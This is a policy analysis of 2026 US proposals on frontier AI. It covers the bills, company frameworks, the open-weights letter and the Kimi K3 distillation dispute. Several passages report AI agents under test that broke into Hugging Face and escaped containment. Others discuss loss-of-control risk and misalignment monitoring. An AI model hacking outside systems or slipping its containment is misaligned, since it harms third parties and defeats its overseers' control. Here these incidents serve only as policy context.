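Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety plan, a report on each significant new model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. Within six months of enactment, they would have to start engaging an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, test the most capable models and publish any disagreement.

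A government agency could act if the developer had not completed or published the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict a model already in use.

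Anthropic presented these powers as options and also suggested ways to limit them. For example, the agency might have to persuade a court before it could impose anything, or it might not be allowed to act on its own judgment of the risk. Under the second limit, a private evaluator's mistaken approval could leave the agency unable to act as long as the developer had done its paperwork properly.

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would warn the developer and recommend safeguards. The developer could still release the model if it published the warning and its response. Under Anthropic's plan, the agency could fine the developer, block its next release or, in an extreme case, restrict the tested model.

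But OpenAI's plan is stricter about timing, because it requires a government evaluation before release. Anthropic's plan requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly", with no fixed point before each release, and its wording on dangerous models refers to models "as deployed". The timing matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. To stop a dangerous open-weight release, a law would need both the pre-release evaluation in OpenAI's plan and the blocking power in Anthropic's.

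### The two House drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft was 269 pages long and had two more supporters from each party (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan wanted comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

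Most of the draft dealt with other matters, such as jobs, education and research. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its frontier section would have made CAISI permanent and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would license private verifiers to check whether a large developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough, which goes further than the Illinois audit. These reviews would take place every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. CAISI's own testing of models would stay voluntary.

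In late July the sponsors introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text of 22 July, divides developers into three tiers:

- Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety plan and hire a compliance auditor every year.
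- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether its precautions are adequate.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could help open-weight developers, who could count their models' value to researchers and small companies as a benefit. However, the bill has no method for weighing those benefits against a small chance of mass death, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

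The bill also adds a power that the sponsors' summary of the June draft does not mention. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", in these steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
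3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it on a fresh finding, and the developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington.

An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. If the clause had been law in June, the government would probably have needed an order to act against Fable 5 for that reason. The secretary could still have limited the order to foreign nationals, because an order can apply to particular categories of people. But officials could still use export controls to restrict a model over a lesser danger, so the clause would not end all informal pressure.

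The bill does not exempt open-weight developers. If a company first sells access to a model and later publishes its weights, the bill treats the release as a "substantial modification" if the release warrants a new risk assessment, and the company must then publish a new report. An emergency order can cover development as well as deployment, so the secretary could stop a dangerous open-weight release before it happened.

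The order would do much less once the weights were published, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could continue to use and modify them. The order would also extend to fine-tuned copies and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, an unusual attempt to deal with distillation.

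### The five texts compared

| | Executive order | OpenAI | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act, 22 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that volunteer, if the model passes a classified cyber threshold | The most capable models, with no figure given | 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue; fuller duties above $500 million | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion a year on AI research | 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending |
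| Dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment, self-improving AI | Catastrophic risks, defined much as in state law | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Weapons, autonomous crime and cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who tests, and how often | Government, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Developer; CAISI before release; yearly compliance audit; periodic outside assessment | Developer; licensed verifier every six months | Developer; independent evaluator "regularly" | Developer; yearly compliance audit; for the largest, a licensed verifier at least every six months |
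| Power to block | None | None | None in the summary, though courts can order compliance | Yes, in several optional forms | Yes, through emergency orders |
| Penalties | None | Promised, without amounts | Up to $1 million a day | Rise with repeat violations and worldwide revenue | Up to $1 million a day; for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day and up to 10 years in prison |
| State laws | Not addressed | Override those on the same risks | Override those on model development for three years | Override only if federal law is at least as strong | Override those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
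| Open weights | No special rule, but the licensing ban mentions publication | No special rule | None in the summary | No special rule for developers | Publishing weights can require a new risk report |

### Three developers and Anthropic's thresholds

None of the five texts exempts a model because it is open, so open-source developers must rely on the thresholds for protection. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a developer is covered only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU uses, and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

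Consider three invented developers. The standard estimate, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives their training computation.

**A start-up** trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and publishes the weights:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

**A large company** earns most of its money from advertising. It trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens and also publishes the weights:

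6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

**A foreign developer** trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, then improves it with answers from an American closed model:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on those answers adds very little to the total compute. If the foreign developer had to teach the model the same skills through trial and error, it might need another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

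| | Start-up | Large company | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Yearly AI revenue | $30 million | $200 million | $700 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $400 million | $12 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Covered by Anthropic's plan? | No, too small | Yes, through its spending | No, too little computation |
| Covered by the FRONTIER Act? | No | Yes, in the top tier | No |

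Under Anthropic's plan, a start-up below the thresholds could publish its model's weights without testing the model. Small open-weight developers want this protection, and the thresholds provide it without relying on a legal definition of open source, which could be disputed. But a developer with little money could still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The plan would impose no duties on the start-up even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

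The large company would have the same duties as a closed developer of its size, but its evaluator would have a harder assessment to make. Anthropic wants evaluators to take "active safeguards" into account when they assess risk, and it did not say how much credit to give safeguards that users can remove. A lenient evaluator could approve an open-weight model because of those safeguards.

The foreign developer meets the financial test twice over but is not covered because it used too little computation in training. It would be covered if it had trained any other model above 10^25 FLOP, though enforcement against a company with no American offices would be difficult. Anthropic's plan would let developers report distillation attacks to the government and to each other. That could help a lab close the accounts used in an attack, but it would not get the resulting model tested.

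Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may need less computation in future, and suggested adding a threshold based on capabilities. The NSA's classified benchmark is already such a threshold. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the testing rule applies to it. A short screening test for every new model above a much lower compute threshold would reduce this problem, but small open-weight developers would then have to run the test or pay for it.

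The FRONTIER Act is less flexible. Officials must set its thresholds at the level that best captures dangerous developers, taking into account more efficient training methods, but they can only raise the thresholds. More efficient training would often be a reason to lower them.

The House drafts would also place lighter requirements on well-funded laboratories with little revenue than Anthropic's plan would. Anthropic's plan would cover a new laboratory that spent $2 billion a year but had almost no revenue, if its models were large enough. The FRONTIER Act would keep that laboratory in the lowest tier, which requires no safety plan or audit, until its revenue over three years exceeded $50 million.

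### Preemption

Trahan faced considerable opposition over overriding state laws before she released the June draft, Roll Call reported. The House Democrats' commission on AI then said in a statement that the draft was inadequate to the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

Khan objected that preemption could come too early. State laws such as SB 53 already work, whereas a federal system needs new standards, staff and evaluators. If Congress overrides the state laws before that system is ready, nobody may be enforcing similar duties for a while. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for preemption once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place", but it's unclear whether that means passed or working.

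If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, its ban on state rules would apply at once, because it has no delayed start. Developers would have to publish a report with each new model from the same day, but large developers would not need a federal safety plan or audit until January 2028. Verifiers would start even later, because the largest developers would have a year to hire one after the government first licensed a verifier with capacity for the work. For most of 2027, California might be unable to enforce its requirement for a safety plan while the federal one had not yet taken effect.

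The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations on developers. A court could read "new" as exempting laws already in force, though the sponsors probably did not intend that, since the bill would then leave much of the existing patchwork of state laws in place.

Supporters of a national standard argue that consistent rules help innovation. They also argue that the June draft left states in charge of how people use AI, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explained. The July bill covers a narrower range of subjects, listing three areas instead of including all laws aimed at model development. But it has no expiry date, and its ban protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. A state could not require a safety plan from the start-up in the example, even though Congress had not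 required one.

On a strict reading, the FRONTIER Act would not meet Anthropic's condition for accepting preemption. Its blocking power is close to the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, but its compute threshold is ten times higher than the framework's, and its fines do not grow with a company's revenue.

### Internal use and emergency powers

A test before release misses any danger that arises while a company is still using the model internally. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made this a practical concern in July. OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors examine powerful internal systems, but its duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". That duty would have covered the break-in only if a model under test counts as deployed.

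Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally have to send the government a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, and the verifiers would have to examine the same risks. The secretary could also suspend development or internal use in an emergency.

This would let the government halt research inside a private company before there was a product to regulate. A developer might reasonably fear that a hostile administration would use the power to punish it. The provisional order is the main weakness, because Commerce would both issue it and decide the developer's appeal. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. In a market where a rival can catch up within months, a 45-day suspension could seriously harm a developer even if it eventually won.

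The bill limits abuse by requiring new facts before a second provisional order on the same conduct and requiring the secretary to inform Congress within three days. Anthropic's framework has a stronger safeguard, the option of going to court first, with a fast procedure for urgent cases. That would make political abuse harder, but a judge would need to understand the technical evidence quickly enough to stop a release.

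Another worry is that the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a disaster caused by a model they had assessed, even if they had been careless. It relies on the government's power to revoke licences rather than on lawsuits. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. Khan suggested that with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be quicker than building a private industry and easier to keep independent. Anthropic also thought a government agency would ideally do this work, but OpenAI and the House sponsors preferred licensed or certified private assessors. The sponsors and senators revisited these choices when they reworked the FRONTIER Act that autumn.

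## The open-weights letter of July 2026 and what followed

In the week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Washington was also arguing about a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Beijing company Moonshot had launched it on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, in tests by the AI evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less.

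Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that these very early results might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work. Customers were still impressed, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

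On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported. Fable 5 came out in June, and export controls then kept it offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Moonshot therefore had less than four weeks to query it before launching K3. That may be enough to improve the last stage of training, but Moonshot must have done most of its work on K3 earlier. It could have queried older Claude models for longer, but Kratsios named only Fable.

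That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that distilled American models, according to Bloomberg reporters Shepard and Eastland. The press also reported that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The evidence for the sanctions threat is better, because a cabinet member made it publicly.

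China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* called this the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation about K3. On 27 July Beijing threatened to retaliate if the United States imposed any penalties.

### The letter's arguments

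Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter on 24 July in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with shepherding it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the version with the first 25 signatories. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, pointed out that the signatories didn't mention China or Moonshot.

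The signatories began by noting that open-source software supports most of the internet and many US military systems. They argued that the country faces a similar choice with AI, and should judge its leadership in AI by how widely the technology spreads rather than by one frontier model. The comparison works better for cost and access than for safety, because a programmer can read open-source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can yet do the same with a model's weights.

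They then made three economic arguments. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for routine tasks. Open weights also create competition among model developers and among companies that sell cloud computing, chips and applications. And they keep customers from depending on one supplier, because a company can keep its data and its improved version of a model on its own machines. These are the letter's strongest points, and Amodei later accepted all three, though he said only that open weights strengthened competition "at least for some use cases".

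The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct" risks. They wrote that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

The signatories still opposed prohibition. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. Closed models are not safe by default, they added, because outsiders may not notice when one fails, and relying on a few of them gives a country single points of failure. With open models, they said, a wide community of researchers could look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

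The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They did not say when a restriction would stop being premature. They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that phrase rules out acting on the results of pre-release tests, because such tests can only predict harm. But the signatories praised rigorous evaluation in the same sentence and took no position in the letter on mandatory testing, so a company could sign it and still support a testing law.

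The letter's paragraph on distillation was also broad enough for companies with opposing interests to sign. The signatories defended the technique but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns. They didn't say whether breaking a lab's terms of use is unlawful, a central dispute over the distillation bills.

### OpenAI's position, day by day

- **22 July.** Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that it had not spelled out. The spokesperson added that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness". They instead showed the need for a way to evaluate new models quickly and get powerful tools to cyber defenders.
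- **24 July.** The letter appeared without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted.
- **24 to 26 July.** OpenAI signed. The exact day is unclear, because Fortune (2026) suggests that Microsoft posted an expanded list with OpenAI's name on the day of the launch, while Axios dated the signature to the weekend. OpenAI did sign before Google, since TechRadar found OpenAI on the list while Google and Anthropic were still missing.

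OpenAI's position changed less than it seems. The spokesperson had defended openness and asked for faster evaluation, which is consistent with the letter, although the Axios headline described OpenAI and Anthropic as uniting "against open models". Signing the letter made it much harder for OpenAI to support a ban on open weights as a category, but OpenAI did not withdraw its June proposal that CAISI test the most capable models before release.

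OpenAI signed the letter, but Dean W. Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported. His post is not company policy, but it suggests that OpenAI's signature did not reflect a settled view inside the company.

### Google, xAI and the missing signature

Google signed the letter over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. Days earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had outlined a plan for overseeing frontier models. Shepard and Eastland compared his plan to one that Bessent had helped develop, in which an independent regulator would vet models with industry input. Google, like OpenAI, evidently saw no conflict between signing the letter and supporting some checks on the most capable models.

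More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, according to the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In late July Axios wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign. Whether that was right depends on xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which was not on Microsoft's list under either name in late November. Its parent company, SpaceX, was on the list and had signed by the time Microsoft posted an updated PDF in August.

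SpaceX was not among the first 25 signatories, and it is unclear when it joined, so Axios may have been a few days early. SpaceXAI was at least a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models for cyber defence. If SpaceX also signed for its AI division, Anthropic is the only one of the largest American developers not on the list. Thinking Machines, a smaller American lab that also joined the alliance, isn't on it either.

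### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open-weight models and explained why he thought one would not work.

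His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. His second fear was that people would misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could increase this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

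He asked for three other measures:

1. **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei argued that China makes too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than America's.
2. **Action on distillation.** Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.
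3. **Mandatory testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei acknowledged a large difficulty with the third measure, which is that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it. He thought China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because they would endanger it too. Without an agreement, an American law could delay an American open-weight model while people kept downloading a Chinese one with the same abilities. The signatories had given a similar warning about restrictions that "drive innovation overseas".

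Amodei also did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. Under the framework Anthropic had published in June, a government agency could block it. He could therefore oppose a ban on all open models while supporting a system that might stop a particular release, though the difference would be small for a developer whose model failed.

Amodei rejected two claims he attributed to the letter, that open-weight models "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The word "necessarily" is his. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to AI safety and that open models "broaden defensive capability", but they did not compare the benefit to defenders with the benefit to attackers. Amodei was therefore answering stronger claims than the signatories had made.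 The missing comparison is still a weakness in the letter, because anyone deciding whether a dangerous model should be public would need it.

### Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers

The answer probably differs between cyberattacks and biology, because defenders work in different ways.

Attackers can exploit a security flaw in a program until its owner fixes it and users install the fix, which takes some organisations months. Defenders therefore benefit from the staged releases that closed labs can offer.

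Defenders who use closed models may also have a head start over attackers who use open ones, if the 93-day gap in general ability that Raschka found in December holds for cyber ability too. That head start is useful only if defenders have access to the closed model and their requests aren't refused.

The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that closed models may not help the victim of an attack investigate it. Two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis described in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself, Axios reported.

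This incident is good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need models they control, and the attackers were closed models. But one incident cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Labs could also solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders a version of their models that refuses less.

Developers will find it hard to build safeguards against cyberattacks into open-weight models. Finding flaws to fix them takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit them, so developers can hardly remove one ability and keep the other. OpenAI's reassuring 2025 test results for gpt-oss applied only to those models, and K3 came out almost a year later.

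Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight, but a hospital with the same model as the attacker would still have to wait for someone to make, test and distribute a vaccine.

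Amodei's argument is weaker about the attack. A would-be attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and he gave no measurement of how much a model reduces the need for skill. He presented the danger as a question for tests to settle. The letter's standard of "demonstrated harms" is still a poor one for biology, because the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic.

Safeguards in open weights look more promising in a 2025 study by researchers from EleutherAI, which later signed the letter, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They filtered documents on dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models with conventional safeguards could withstand.

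However, these models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An attacker with the right documents and a larger model that reasons well might not need the knowledge the developer left out. Amodei pointed to research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as another possible approach, but described it only as promising.

On this evidence, the letter's case for wide access is reasonable for cyber defence but weak for biology. Safeguards may work better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, because a developer can leave much of the dangerous biology out of a model without making it worse at other tasks. A testing law would therefore need separate criteria for the two dangers.

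### How companies used the letter in Washington

Huang was due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, on 28 July, according to Shepard and Eastland. A week earlier Warner had called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models as part of a framework for AI legislation. The letter did not oppose such tests, so the two men could have agreed on them, but it is unclear whether they did.

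The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that Huang also met Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The administration was then working on its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Unnamed sources told the outlet that the framework did not cover open models but could do so later. An exemption matters little while the review is voluntary, but it would matter much more if Congress later made the review compulsory and kept the same scope.

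Other signatories argued mainly against a ban. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman met Senator Ted Cruz on 29 July. Axios had reported beforehand that Altman would talk to lawmakers about upcoming models, so the meeting is not evidence that he lobbied on open weights.

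In August, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg urged the government to lower the barriers to American open models. Meta goes further than the letter by rejecting any review before release. Meta and OpenAI both signed the letter, although Meta opposed compulsory tests and OpenAI was asking for them. A lawmaker can therefore cite the list of signatories as evidence that the industry opposes a ban, but not that it opposes testing.

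### The House bill on American open models

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and one of the committee's subcommittees approved it on 1 September. According to Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to:

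- identify what keeps people from adopting American open models, and work with American companies and start-ups to address it;
- assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including risks to personal data and supply chains, censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons;
- publish its findings, and compare the adoption, cost and performance of those models with "qualified" American open models.

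A qualified model must come from US persons, and models from covered nations or companies they control do not count. Mistral was one of the letter's first signatories, but its models would probably not qualify because it is French. It is unclear from the office's description whether a model would qualify if an American start-up made it by fine-tuning K3, since Moonshot would have done most of the training.

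As Evans' office describes it, the bill would promote open models but would not exempt their developers from a testing law or stop Congress, the states or the president from restricting a release. It would not ban Chinese models either, though an official report on their risks might deter buyers. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) went further and proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights.

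*GT Voice*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The criticism is partly fair. An American open model could help someone build a weapon just as easily as a foreign one, but the risk assessment Evans' office describes covers only models from adversaries. Still, some of the risks on the list, such as censorship and access to Americans' data, are good reasons to examine Chinese models more closely.

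The editorial also cited a report that on 25 August open-weight models handled 54 percent of the tokens on a service run by Vercel, an American hosting company. The report attributed the surge in their use mainly to Chinese models. Vercel's customers are software developers, so the figure does not represent the whole market, but it helps explain why Evans wanted to know what keeps people from choosing American models.

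### Restrictions by December

As of 4 December 2026, neither Congress nor the administration appears to have restricted the publication or use of open-weight models. In mid-September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

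The government moved further on chips, the first of Amodei's three measures. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, according to Lau and colleagues. Lawmakers were also circulating defence bill wording that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Support for such controls grew after a scandal that led Huang to resign on 12 November, although Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. Tighter controls could limit the models Moonshot trains next but would not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

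## Mandatory rules in the Senate talks and rival drafts, September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three senators tried to write a law that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, but Congress did not restrict open-weight models. OpenAI, which had wanted only voluntary tests in March 2025, was by then asking Congress for mandatory rules, and Anthropic was privately circulating its own bill.

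### What the summer's break-ins changed

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, but most of the companies' earlier proposals dealt with models that customers could already use or would soon be able to use.

In September OpenAI asked for a rule requiring developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets around its security controls. Anthropic made two similar changes when it turned its June framework into a bill. The bill would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, and would require developers to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces a statement describing these changes by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. The post is hostile to the bill but calls the power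 over internal use a big improvement that, in its view, would have been a "complete non-starter" before the Hugging Face attack.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging developers to hold back the most advanced systems while researchers study the dangers. NDTV Profit reported that Altman and Musk quickly embraced it. Trump called fears for human survival "a hoax", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought market forces would be enough to make companies careful.

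### What the companies wanted by the autumn

On 9 September, OpenAI called for national rules. Stanciuc listed its six requests: common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, monitoring for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), the written notice described above, and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment.

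Whether the last request amounts to blocking power depends on who controls the gate. If the developer runs the evaluation and judges the result, the gate is little more than a step in the company's own safety plan. OpenAI's policy agenda left open whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, so the word "gate" is not enough to show that the company supports blocking power.

Six days later Chris Lehane told reporters that OpenAI favoured the federal framework from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and also supported the bill taking shape in the Senate. "Whatever we can get through," he said. His comments are good evidence that OpenAI wanted a federal law with outside checks, but only weakly suggest that it endorsed every clause of the FRONTIER Act, such as the commerce secretary's emergency orders, which OpenAI's own proposals do not request. The Senate bill had no public text to endorse.

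**Google.** The company's main statement was still its June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the standards. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in the announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, that FARO could "verify independent, voluntary audits".

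Google compares FARO to several existing bodies, including three with very different powers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets and enforces binding standards for the power grid. The American Medical Association is a membership body that cannot take away a doctor's licence. FARO could be a strict regulator if it had FINRA's powers, even without government approval of releases, but it would be closer to the medical association if it only verified voluntary audits.

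Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticised the plan for helping to decide which harms lawmakers treat as specific to AI and which they leave to existing law. That is a fair concern about everyday uses of AI, but for catastrophic risks, the balance between the industry representatives and independent members who would sit on FARO's governing body probably matters more.

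In his August essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warned that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". He offered to give the government models and technical staff before training finished. He also called for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta was the only one of the five companies to do so explicitly.

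Early access would give officials more warning than a test just before release. It would help them most with open-weight models, because they could prepare defences before the weights were public. However, a partly trained model can be much less capable than the finished one. Meta's plan would also give officials no power to delay a release if they found a danger.

Microsoft's fullest statement of its views is still its 2023 blueprint, which proposed licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them. Developers would also notify the government before large training runs. More recently, Brad Smith has criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", but this doesn't show whether Microsoft still wants licences. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and helped to organise the open-weights letter in 2026, so lawmakers should be careful about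 citing the blueprint as its current position.

**xAI.** Musk does not appear to have published a detailed plan. This autumn he has supported Amodei's essay and, in September, signed a White House accord, but both commit him to a principle at most, though he endorsed a testing bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

| Company | Main statement | Check before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
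| Anthropic | June 2026 framework, September essay | Developer's own tests; independent evaluator at regular intervals | Yes, for a new agency |
| OpenAI | June blueprint, September call for national rules | Compulsory evaluation | Left open |
| Google | June 2026 white paper | Developer certifies itself to FARO | No discretionary government power |
| Meta | August 2026 essay | None; government sees the model during training | None |
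| Microsoft | 2023 blueprint | Licence | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| xAI | No detailed statement | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic also had the most ambitious ideas for international cooperation. It has suggested slowing recursive self-improvement through a treaty with China modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Zuckerberg discussed cooperation only between the labs and the US government.

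### The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks

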